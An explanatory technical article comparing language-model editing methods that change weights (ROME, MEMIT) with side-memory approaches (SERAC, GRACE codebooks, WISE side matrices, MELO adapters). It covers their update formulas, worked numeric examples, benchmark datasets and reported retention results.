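# Side-Memory and Codebook Editors Compared with Editing a Language Model's Weights

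## What are the two ways of editing facts in a language model, and how are they judged?

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a family of techniques for changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model keeps giving the answers its training text supported, even if they were wrong or have since gone out of date, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is far too expensive. A request to change one fact is called an edit, and it consists of a subject, a relation and a new object. For example, given the edit (the Space Needle, is located in the city of, Paris), an editor changes the model so that it completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", ideally without changing any other answer.

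There are two broad types of editor. An in-weight editor changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A side-memory editor freezes the weights and keeps each edit in a separate store, with a rule for when to use it. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier survey in making the same distinction, between methods that modify a model's parameters and methods that preserve them. The two types differ most over long runs of edits, where side-memory editors usually retain more.

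### The MLP layer as a memory

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "Needle" can include the information that "Space" came before it. The MLP then works on each position separately.

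The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by an input matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, producing a vector *k*. It then multiplies *k* by an output matrix *W*, and the layer adds the product, *v* = *Wk*, to the running vector. These matrices are large. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions of the output matrix in one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as 11,008 by 4,096, or about 45 million numbers.

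The equation *v* = *Wk* also describes a lookup, in which the vector *k* is the key, the matrix *W* is the table, and the vector *v* is the value retrieved. Kohonen and Anderson described this linear associative memory in 1972. If the columns of a matrix *K* are keys and the columns of *V* are their values, then a *W* that makes *WK* as close as possible to *V* will return roughly the right value for each key. *W* stores all the associations in the same numbers, so unlike an ordinary table, it has no row or cell that belongs to one fact.

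Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave evidence that models recall facts in this way. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored individual internal states from the run without noise. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs 1.6. The experiment locates the step that matters for recall, but the idea that *W* works as a linear memory is still a modelling assumption, supported mainly by the success of edits based on it.

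### Writing an edit into *W*

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes *W* in a single layer so that one key returns a new value. ROME first computes the subject's key *k*\*, which is the vector *k* at the subject's last token, averaged over several short random prefixes so that it does not depend on one context. It then uses gradient descent to find a value *v*\* that makes the model predict the new object when *v*\* replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that editing the Space Needle's location does not stop the model from calling it a tower. Finally, ROME solves a small optimization problem to find a new *W* that returns exactly *v*\* for *k*\* while keeping the old associations as intact as possible.

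$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \ \text{ such that } \ \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here *W* is the original matrix and *Ŵ* the edited one, while *K* and *V* hold the keys and values already stored. The term *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the gap between the value the edit requires and the value *W* now returns. The matrix *C* = *KKᵀ* describes which directions the existing keys occupy, and its inverse shifts the update away from the directions they occupy most. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so ROME estimates *C* from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia text through the model. The denominator is a number that scales the update. The update is "rank-one" because it is one column vector, Λ, times one row vector.

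A small case shows the arithmetic. If *C* is the identity matrix, a simplification that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, use in their analysis, the change to *W* is just (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ divided by the squared length of *k*\*. Let keys have three entries and values two, and let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad Wk_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

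where *k*\* stands for the Space Needle, (2, 0) leads the model to say "Seattle" and (4, 2) leads it to say "Paris". The gap is (2, 2) and the squared length of *k*\* is 2, so Λ = (1, 1) and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns (4, 2) for the Space Needle, as required. A second subject with the key (0, 1, 0) still gets its old value, (0, 2), because its key is at right angles to *k*\*. A third subject, say Pike Place Market, has the key (1, 0, 0), which overlaps with *k*\*. Its value moves from (1, 0) to (2, 1), although nobody asked for a change. This is interference: writing one association alters the value that another key returns. The size of the shift is half the gap, and Hu and colleagues derive the general rule. Writing an edit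 at a key *a* shifts the value at any other key *b* by the gap times

$$\frac{a^T C^{-1} b}{a^T C^{-1} a}$$

which is ½ here. The coefficient is zero only when the two keys are orthogonal after a rescaling by *C*.

### MEMIT, and the order in which edits arrive

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends the method to thousands of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the requirement that each new association hold exactly and minimize the total squared error over old and new associations together. The resulting change to *W* is

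$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where *K*₁ holds the new keys, *R* holds the gap for each of them, and *C*₀ is the estimate of *C* times a constant that sets how much weight the old associations get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares term in MEMIT. The softer term is what permits a direct formula for many edits at once.

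MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8 in ascending order and gives each a roughly equal share of the change. After editing each layer, it recomputes the keys for the next one, because changing a layer alters the inputs to later layers.

A formula for many edits can be applied on two schedules. Batch editing solves for all edits together in one update from the original weights. Sequential editing applies them one at a time or in small groups, so each update starts from a matrix that earlier updates have changed. Deployed models would mostly need sequential editing, because corrections arrive over time.

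The small example shows how much the schedule can matter. Suppose a second edit asks that Pike Place Market, whose key now returns (2, 1), should return (2, 3). The gap is (0, 2), and the same update rule adds 2 to the lower left entry of the matrix. The new edit holds, but the Space Needle's key now returns (4, 4) instead of (4, 2), so the second edit has damaged the first. Solving for both edits together from the original *W* gives

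$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\3&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

which returns the requested value for both subjects and leaves the key (0, 1, 0) alone. The matrix had room for both edits, and the sequential rule did not find the solution.

### Keeping the edit outside *W*

A side-memory editor avoids writing to *W* at all. The separate store takes one of three main forms:

- A codebook is a list of stored keys, each with its own value, which the editor searches when a query arrives. GRACE is the standard example.
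- A side matrix is a trainable copy of one MLP weight matrix. The copy takes the edits while the original stays frozen, as in WISE.
- A routed adapter is a small trainable module, often a pair of thin matrices whose product corrects a layer's output, together with a rule that picks which adapter, if any, a query should use.

Other designs include external memory modules and methods that insert retrieved text into the prompt, both listed in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). SERAC (2022), an early system, sent queries about edited facts through a separate set of parameters, and its developers tested it on up to 75 edits.

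Each of these stores needs a router, the rule that decides for every query whether the edit store or the original weights answer. In-weight editors have no router, so after an edit every query passes through the altered *W*, and an unrelated question can get a changed answer. With a side memory, an unrelated question that the router sends to the original weights gets the same answer as before, but a reworded question about an edited fact gets the new answer only if the router sends it to the edit store.

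### Three measures and two datasets

Researchers score editors on three measures. Wang and colleagues define them for a run of *T* edits as follows, where *f*₀ is the unedited model, *f*_T is the model after the last edit, and the sums run over all *T* edits:

$$\text{Rel.} = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x_t) = y_t\big), \quad \text{Gen.} = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x'_t) = y_t\big), \quad \text{Loc.} = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\big(f_T(x^{loc}_t) = f_0(x^{loc}_t)\big)$$

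Reliability (Rel.) is the share of all edits so far that the model still answers correctly on the original wording *x*ₜ, where *y*ₜ is the requested answer. Generalization (Gen.) is the share that also hold for a reworded question *x*′ₜ. Locality (Loc.) is the share of unrelated questions whose answer the edits leave unchanged. The model under test is always the final one, so an edit that worked at first and disappeared later counts as a failure. One record that Wang and colleagues print supplies a question for each measure:

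| Measure | Question | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Which continent is Berkner Island in? | "South America" |
| Generalization | On which continent is Berkner Island located? | "South America" |
| Locality | who gets the golden boot if its a tie? | The unedited model's own answer |

The record comes from ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset in which each record contains a question, its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question. At least this record would teach the model an error, because Berkner Island belongs to Antarctica, although Meng and colleagues describe all the dataset's records as true facts.

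CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, contains 21,919 records that replace a true fact with a false one. Each has two rewordings of the edited statement and a set of questions about neighbouring subjects. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University changes from Ankara to Glasgow, and the questions test whether the model still places the Turkish Red Crescent, among others, in Ankara.

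CounterFact is the harder test of locality because it asks about subjects similar to the edited one, and an edit mostly spills over onto those. ZsRE draws its unrelated questions from a huge range of possible facts, and Meng and colleagues found that its locality score is insensitive to this damage. A perfect locality score on ZsRE is therefore weaker evidence that an edit left other facts unchanged than it seems.

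Scores also depend on how a paper defines success. The ROME and MEMIT papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". On CounterFact, they count an edit as successful if the model merely gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, so a model with no preference between the two would score about 50%. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0% on the original wording and 96.4% on rewordings. Its score on neighbouring subjects was 75.4%, down from 78.1% before editing.

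After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2% on the three measures, about what chance would give. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%, and the unedited model scored 83.5% on the last measure. Meng and colleagues applied ROME's edits one at a time and MEMIT's in a single batch, so the gap reflects the editing schedule as well as the method.

### Collapse and saturation

Collapse is the failure of a model's edits or general abilities after many edits, whatever the cause. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported an early instance with MEMIT. As MEMIT edited 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time, the model's score on neighbouring subjects fell continuously, although ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did.

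One possible explanation of collapse is saturation, which means the store cannot take another association without losing others, however the update is computed. The small matrix from the worked example can become saturated. Once it holds values for the keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), every other key with three entries is a combination of those three, and its value follows from theirs. For example, the key (1, 1, 0) must return the sum of the first two values. An edit that assigns it any other value must change at least one of the three stored values. The earlier loss of the Space Needle association was not caused by saturation, because a matrix that satisfied both edits existed.

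Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation for real models. Hu and colleagues argue that models store more associations than they can keep at right angles to one another, "due to capacity constraints", and that the resulting interference builds up with each edit. Their derivation applies to ROME's update with *C* fixed at its original value, so it doesn't show whether a better rule would have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which edits enlarge *W*, a larger *W* leads the editor to compute larger target values, and writing those values enlarges *W* again. This loop doesn't depend on the matrix being full.

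Liu, Liu and colleagues compared sequential and batch editing directly, using CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. Under sequential editing, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit (an in-weight editor that confines its updates to directions the pretrained keys barely use) failed after only 2,000 edits, with sharp drops in editing success and in accuracy on a sentiment classification test. Batch editing, which computes all the edits in a single solve, still worked at 10,000, so the weights were not full at 2,000, at least by these two tests.

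Separate stores could retain more edits than the weights do even if the weights were not full. A side-memory editor adds storage, which would help if the weights had no room left, but it also keeps the edits out of the matrix that the pretrained facts share, which would help even if there were plenty of room. A retention score alone cannot distinguish these two effects. Evidence that the weights were full would have to come from an in-weight editor that used the best available update and still lost old associations whenever it added a new one.

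## How does a codebook editor store and find an edit?

SERAC, an early side-memory editor, is a wrapper around an unchanged base model. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. It stores each edit in a cache as a short plain-text entry, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each entry is relevant to it. If the highest estimate is below 0.5, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, SERAC passes the question and the highest-scoring entry to a second, smaller language model, the counterfactual model, which answers as though the entry were true.

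Mitchell and colleagues trained SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model in advance on a dataset of example edits, each with questions whose answers the edit should change and questions whose answers it should not. After that, SERAC stores a new edit without further training by adding it to the cache, using about 3 KB. Adding edits one at a time therefore produces exactly the same model as adding them together. The in-weight editors in the comparison did not guarantee this.

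Mitchell and colleagues applied ten ZsRE edits at once to T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. SERAC gave the requested answer to 98.6% of reworded questions and changed 0.9% of unrelated answers. A harder version of the test added questions that require some reasoning from the edit ("True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM") and unrelated questions that closely resemble it. Success fell to 91.3%, mostly because the classifier recognized only 85.5% of the harder questions that an edit should change. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those questions correctly.

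A false match often leads to a wrong answer, because the counterfactual model (T5-small in these tests) holds far fewer facts than the base model. It answered only 12.3% of ordinary unrelated questions correctly. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes SERAC for this and for retrieving only one edit, which means it can't combine two edits that both bear on a question.

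Mitchell and colleagues also ran a much simpler baseline that is close to a codebook. It stores the average internal vector for each edited question along with the new answer. If the vector for an incoming question lies within a fixed distance of a stored one, the baseline returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the base model responds. The baseline scored 94.4% on the ordinary test and 51.5% on the harder one, where repeating the stored answer is often wrong.

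### What a GRACE codebook contains

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) builds a full editor from this kind of lookup. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach a codebook to one chosen layer of a frozen model. Each row has a key, a value and a radius.

The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the edit's prompt. GRACE saves it without training it. The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds it with up to 100 steps of gradient descent, which adjust the value so that the model produces the requested answer while every original weight stays fixed. The radius is the distance within which a query matches the key. In the T5 experiments, the chosen layer is the output matrix of an MLP, so the key is the vector *k* in *v* = *Wk*, and the stored value replaces *Wk*.

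For an incoming vector *h*, GRACE finds the nearest key and checks whether *h* lies within that key's radius:

$$\text{output}(h) = \begin{cases} v_{i} & \text{if } d(h, k_{i}) < \epsilon_{i} \\ \text{the original layer's output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad i = \arg\min_j d(h, k_j)$$

Here *d* is Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The editor checks only the nearest key's radius, so a query outside it goes to the original weights, even if it lies within the larger radius of a key farther away.

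Since every token has its own vector, GRACE also needs a rule for where to write the value. In classification tasks, it writes the value at every position. In autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, it takes the query from the last token of the prompt and replaces the layer's output only at that position. The whole answer therefore depends on one replaced vector, which affects later tokens only through their attention to that position. In tests on T5, replacing only the last token's vector best preserved the model's original abilities when the codebook was in an early layer, but not when it was in a late one.

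### Adding, expanding and splitting rows

When a new edit arrives, GRACE measures the distance *d* from the edit's query to the nearest existing key. That key has a current radius *ε*, and every new row starts with a radius *ε*₀ that the user sets in advance.

- Add: if *d* is greater than *ε* + *ε*₀, the two regions cannot overlap, and GRACE creates a new row with radius *ε*₀.
- Expand: if *d* is smaller and the nearest row already gives the requested answer, GRACE creates no row and enlarges the old radius to *ε* + *ε*₀, which takes in the new query.
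- Split: if *d* is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE creates a new row and sets both radii to *d*/2, so that the two regions touch without overlapping.

Applied literally, the split rule fails when someone edits the same prompt again with a different answer. The distance is then 0, so both radii become 0, neither row can match, and the model answers with its original weights.

GRACE's published code also differs from its published algorithm. In a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the expand step sets the radius to *d* instead of *ε* + *ε*₀, and GRACE then keeps training the matched row's value on the new wording. The code checks whether two answers agree by comparing the averages of their token numbers. In autoregressive models, those averages include a filler number for every prompt token, so a rewording of a different length can be treated as a conflict and cause a split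 even when the answer is the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting radius is 3, and the first edit moves the Space Needle to Paris. One paraphrase of the question is at distance 2 from the stored key, another is at distance 5, and an unrelated question is at distance 4. A question about Smith Tower, another Seattle building, is also at distance 2, so the model now answers "Paris" for Smith Tower too. A user then submits a second edit with the answer "Seattle". Its distance from the first key, 2, is less than the sum of the two radii, 3 + 3, and the answers differ, so GRACE splits the region and reduces both radii to 1.

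| Query | Distance to the Space Needle key | Distance to the Smith Tower key | After the first edit, starting radius 3 | After the first edit, starting radius 6 | After the second edit, either starting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, original wording | 0 | 2 | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Space Needle, first paraphrase | 2 | 2.8 | Paris | Paris | Original weights |
| Space Needle, second paraphrase | 5 | 5.4 | Original weights | Paris | Original weights |
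| Smith Tower | 2 | 0 | Paris | Paris | Seattle, from its own row |
| Unrelated question | 4 | 6 | Original weights | Paris | Original weights |

The second edit corrects the answer about Smith Tower, but the first paraphrase now falls outside the smaller radius, and the model answers "Seattle" to it again. No radius around the first key could separate these two queries, because both lie at distance 2 from it.

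A starting radius of 6 would have covered both paraphrases and the unrelated question. GRACE would also have merged or split rows at distances of up to 12 instead of 6, which makes the codebook smaller. In one run of 1,000 inputs on T5, a starting radius of 0.1 produced 547 keys. Larger radii produced fewer keys but somewhat weakened the model's original abilities. The starting radius does not affect the radii set after a split, which depend only on the distance between the keys.

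Radii are not comparable between setups. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) runs GRACE as a baseline with a starting radius of 1.0, but uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, instead of straight-line distance. Under the usual definition of cosine distance, a radius of 1.0 covers every vector less than 90 degrees from the key.

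### The original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three streams of edits, using models that are old and small by current standards. In each stream, an editor received one correction at a time and no other data.

The first stream used a 60-million-parameter T5 model and 200 ZsRE questions in five wordings each, for 1,000 edits. The second used a 110-million-parameter BERT model that sorts US Supreme Court opinions into 11 topics. Hartvigsen and colleagues merged some of the topics in cases from before 1982, trained the classifier on those cases, and then corrected its errors on later cases that kept the original labels. The third used GPT2-XL and 238 short biographies written by GPT-3. Each of the 1,392 edits replaced a false sentence with the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia.

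The two most important scores are edit retention, which is the score on the edits after the last one is made, and test retention, which is the score on data the model handled before editing. The score is F1 for ZsRE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and accuracy for court cases. For the biographies it is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Each cell gives edit retention first and test retention second.

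| Method | ZsRE, T5 | Court cases, BERT | Biographies, GPT2-XL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | .31 / .72 | .55 / .99 | 132.7 / 15.98 |
| Fine-tuning | .82 / .56 | .52 / .52 | 28.14 / 1,449.3 |
| Fine-tuning, with periodic retraining on past edits | .99 / .27 | .83 / .67 | 35.34 / 2,394.3 |
| MEND | .27 / .25 | .27 / .19 | 1,754.9 / 1,369.8 |
| Defer | .31 / .72 | .41 / .33 | 133.3 / 8,183.7 |
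| Memory | .27 / .25 | .20 / .21 | 79.30 / 25.47 |
| ROME | not run | not run | 103.82 / 30.28 |
| GRACE | .96 / .69 | .82 / .81 | 7.14 / 15.84 |

Fine-tuning kept many of the edits but damaged the rest of the model's performance, most severely in GPT2-XL. GRACE had the best balance on all three streams, but its accuracy on the older court cases fell from .99 to .81. Because GRACE keeps the original weights frozen, the codebook must have matched older documents that it should have left to those weights.

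The comparison also favoured GRACE in some ways. MEND trains a second network to predict weight changes. It normally learns from a set of example edits, but Hartvigsen and colleagues withheld these from every method. ROME is designed for edits that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, but here it had to insert whole sentences. SERAC needs training data before it can accept any edit, so Hartvigsen and colleagues replaced it with an imitation called Defer. Defer has two one-layer networks, one that estimates whether to defer to the original layer and one that predicts a new output, and both train on the edits as they arrive. On ZsRE, Defer's scores equal those of the unedited model, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing by the end. This result is weak evidence of how SERAC itself would perform.

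GRACE needed 137 keys for the 1,000 ZsRE edits (7.3 edits per key), 252 keys for 381 edits to the court classifier (1.5 per key), and 1,341 keys for the 1,392 biography edits (1.04 per key). The main reason for the difference is that each row returns one value, which leads to one answer, so a codebook needs at least as many rows as distinct answers. Nearly every biography edit has a different target sentence, so almost none can share a row.

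The ZsRE stream contains five wordings of each question, all with the same answer, and the wordings are often close enough together for one row to cover them. For example, one row covered five versions of a question asking which war Carlos W. Colby fought in. There were 137 rows for the 200 questions, so some rows apparently covered several questions with the same answer.

The court classifier has only 11 possible answers, but GRACE used more than 11 keys because opinions on the same topic are long and varied, and their vectors usually lay too far apart to merge. The number of keys therefore depends on how often answers repeat and how tightly the layer groups inputs that share an answer.

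The ZsRE figures also depend on GRACE receiving five wordings of each fact. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports far lower scores on rewordings when GRACE receives only one.

### Why rows do not interfere

Suppose an edit created a row with key *k*ₐ and value *v*ₐ. GRACE changes a single layer and the layers below it stay frozen, so the same prompt always produces the query *k*ₐ, at distance 0 from the stored key. Unless a later edit has exactly the same key, this row is the nearest. Its radius is positive, so GRACE returns *v*ₐ however many rows it has added since. Training another row doesn't alter *v*ₐ, because each value has its own parameters. Rows therefore don't interfere when their keys overlap, as edits to *W* do. A user can also undo an edit by deleting its row, without changing the other values.

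The guarantee covers the exact wording of an edit that has its own row, but not an edit that GRACE absorbed into an existing row by expanding the radius. Suppose, in the Space Needle example, that the second paraphrase had arrived as an edit before the one about Smith Tower. GRACE would have expanded the first row's radius to 6. The Smith Tower edit would then have cut the radius to 1, and the model would have gone back to "Seattle" for a wording that somebody had already corrected. Such losses may partly explain why GRACE's edit retention is below a perfect score. Hartvigsen and colleagues suspect another cause in one of T5's later layers, where training a value sometimes fails to produce the right answer in the first place.

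The argument uses only the fact that the original weights do not change, so it does not depend on how much they already store. It would hold equally for a model with plenty of spare capacity or one with random weights. The fact that GRACE retains 1,000 edits is evidence that the lookup and the training of values work as designed, but not that *W* could not have stored the same edits.

The Memory method in the table suggests that freezing the weights does not by itself protect the edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues built it as a softer version of GRACE's codebook, with 50 trained vectors outside the original weights and a small attention network that blends them into one output for each query. Every edit adjusts the same vectors and network. After the ZsRE stream, Memory scored .27 on the edits, below the unedited model's .31. This poor retention is what one would expect if later edits overwrote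 earlier ones, which can happen in any store whose edits share trained parameters, whether it is inside or outside the original weights. Memory also has no rule for deferring to the original layer, which probably accounts for much of its loss on the test data.

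## How do editors with a second weight matrix or routed adapters work?

GRACE gives each edit, or each group of nearby edits with the same answer, its own vector. WISE instead trains all its edits into one side matrix, the same size as the MLP matrix it stands in for. Wang and colleagues designed WISE to answer reworded questions better than a codebook does, without the damage that in-weight editors do to unrelated answers.

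### WISE's side matrix and router

WISE copies the output matrix *W* of one MLP to make a side matrix *W*′. In LLaMA-2-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, Wang and colleagues used layer 27. The choice of layer matters. Editing worked badly in layers 0, 1 and 31, with locality as low as 0.096, while layer 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization with perfect locality.

To make an edit, WISE runs gradient descent on *W*′ until the model gives the requested answer. It trains on the question both alone and preceded by short strings of random text that the model generates. Leaving out these strings lowered reliability by 0.15 and generalization by 0.17 after 1,000 edits.

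WISE has no stored keys to compare a query with. Its router measures how far the two matrices disagree about the query:

$$\Delta(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k\|_2$$

Here *k* is the key for query *x*, so Δ is the length of the difference between the two outputs. WISE computes Δ for each edit just after training it and keeps the smallest value so far as a threshold *ε*. The layer's output is then

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} W'k & \text{if } \Delta(x) > \epsilon \\ Wk & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

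Read literally, the rule sends the edit that set the threshold to the original weights, because that edit's Δ only equals *ε* and the rule requires it to be greater. A working version needs to count ties as matches or lower the threshold slightly. WISE also doesn't remeasure Δ for old edits, so later training could push one edit's Δ below *ε*.

Nothing so far would keep Δ small for unrelated questions. WISE therefore adds a margin loss to the training objective, which compares the edit *x*ₑ with an unrelated example *x*ᵢ:

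$$L_a = \max(0,\ \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\ \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max(0,\ \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i)))$$

- The term with *α* penalizes an unrelated example whose Δ is above 5.
- The term with *β* penalizes an edit whose Δ is below 20.
- The term with *γ* penalizes a gap between the two of less than 10.

The numbers are the default settings. If the edit has a Δ of 16 and the unrelated example a Δ of 9, the loss is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. Once the first two terms reach zero, the gap between the two Δ values is at least 15, so the third term adds to the loss only while one of the others is positive. Because of this loss, WISE needs unrelated text during editing, unlike GRACE.

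After 1,000 ZsRE edits, almost all unrelated questions had a Δ below 10, and the router sent the edited questions and their rewordings to *W*′. Locality fell when Wang and colleagues trained without the margin loss.

### The side matrix as an associative memory

Each step of gradient descent changes *W*′ by a column vector times a key, which is the same form as ROME's update. If *η* is the learning rate and *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at step *t*, then

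$$W' - W = -\eta \sum_t g_t k_t^T, \qquad (W' - W)\,k = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,(k_t^T k)$$

This ignores the random masks described below. The second equation gives the shift that the edits cause in the value of any key *k*. So *W*′ is a linear associative memory like *W*, with the same kind of interference between overlapping keys. The router's Δ is the length of that shift. In effect, WISE classifies a query as concerning an edit when the edits interfere with it strongly enough.

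Suppose the edit in the Space Needle example goes into *W*′ instead of *W*, by the same update rule, and ties count as matches. The Space Needle's value shifts by (2, 2), so *ε* is 2.83. Pike Place Market's value shifts by (1, 1), which gives a Δ of 1.41. This is below *ε*, so the router sends it to *W*, where its old value is intact. The interference remains in *W*′, but the router keeps it from affecting the output for Pike Place Market.

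Suppose the Pike Place Market edit also goes into *W*′. This moves the Space Needle's value in *W*′ from (4, 2) to (4, 4), as it did in *W*. The two subjects now have Δ values of 4.47 and 3.16. Both are above the threshold, so the router correctly sends both to *W*′, and the model gets the damaged value for the Space Needle. The router separates edits from pretrained facts, but it doesn't prevent edits in *W*′ from interfering with one another.

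Δ also grows with the length of *k*. After the first edit alone, a key with the same direction as Pike Place Market's but three times the length would have a Δ of 4.24 and go to *W*′, whatever the question was about.

Some of WISE's errors look like blends of the requested answer and another one. Asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, the edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the requested "Aki Kaurismäki", and it named the builder of a ship as "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of "Lockheed Shipbuilding". Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to edits that training had not fully fitted. Interference from later edits could also cause them, and we can't tell from the examples alone which cause is responsible.

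### Sharding and merging

WISE tries to limit interference by training different groups of edits in different parts of the side matrix. It divides the edits into shards, two by default, and gives each shard its own copy of the matrix and a random mask. The mask lets gradient descent change only 20% of the weights, about 9 million of the 45 million in LLaMA-2-7B. Two random masks overlap in about 4% of the matrix, or 1.8 million weights. The reasoning is that a few edits spread over the whole matrix tend to overfit, while many edits crowded into a small part of it overwrite one another.

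When every shard is full, WISE merges the copies into one matrix. It subtracts *W* from each copy to get that shard's changes and combines them with Ties-Merge, an existing method for merging models, in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest changes in each shard to zero.
2. For each number in the matrix, it picks the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change.
3. It averages only the nonzero changes that have that sign.

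If one shard raised a number by 0.6, Ties-Merge keeps +0.6 whether the other shard lowered that number by 0.2 or never changed it. A plain average would give 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Wang and colleagues merged two copies that held 50 ZsRE edits each. Plain averaging gave a reliability of 0.63 and a generalization of 0.61, compared with 0.85 and 0.81 for Ties-Merge. They conclude that a merge has to resolve changes that point in opposite directions. Plain averaging probably also does worse because it halves changes made by only one shard, since with these masks a changed number is about eight times as likely to belong to one shard as to both.

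WISE-Merge, one version of WISE, repeatedly merges new edits into a single side matrix. The other, WISE-Retrieve, starts another side matrix when the current one is full, computes Δ for each, and uses the one with the largest Δ if that Δ exceeds the threshold. Edits interfere less in this version, but the router must also pick the right matrix, which it did correctly only about 60% of the time after 3,000 edits.

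WISE adds little memory use or inference time. One side matrix takes 0.18 GB, or 0.64% of the 28 GB that LLaMA-2-7B needs at full precision, and measured GPU memory rose by 4%. WISE-Merge increased inference time by about 3% regardless of the number of edits. WISE-Retrieve, which adds matrices one at a time, increased it by about 7% after 3,000 edits.

Wang and colleagues contrast this fixed size with stores that keep growing, but a codebook starts out much smaller. A GRACE row attached to the same matrix would need 11,008 numbers for its key and 4,096 for its value, so the codebook would need about 3,000 rows to match the size of WISE's side matrix.

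### MELO's routed low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes a frozen matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to it. The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. For a LLaMA-2-7B matrix with 45 million weights, a rank-2 adapter would have about 30,000. A single adapter trained on each edit in turn tends to lose the earlier ones.

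*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving each batch of edits its own block of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, with rank 2 or 4. The blocks don't overlap, so training on a new batch can't change older blocks. Edits within a batch share a block, but MELO trains them together, much as batch editing solves for its edits in one update. For the same number of edits, larger batches require fewer blocks.

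MELO picks a block with an index that resembles GRACE's codebook. Each edit's key is the model's internal vector at the last token in one chosen layer, and the value stored with it is the number of the block that learned the edit. MELO clusters nearby keys whose edits have the same answer, and gives each cluster a radius around the average of its keys. For a new query, it finds the nearest cluster. If the query lies within that cluster's radius, MELO finds the nearest key inside the cluster and adds that key's block to the frozen weights. Otherwise it adds nothing.

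An edit that joins an existing cluster therefore keeps its own key and its own block, whereas in GRACE it would have to rely on the matched row. MELO can still lose edits. When a new edit is close to a cluster with a different answer, MELO shrinks the old cluster and deletes the keys that now fall outside it. The block that learned those edits is unchanged, but queries can no longer reach it through the deleted keys.

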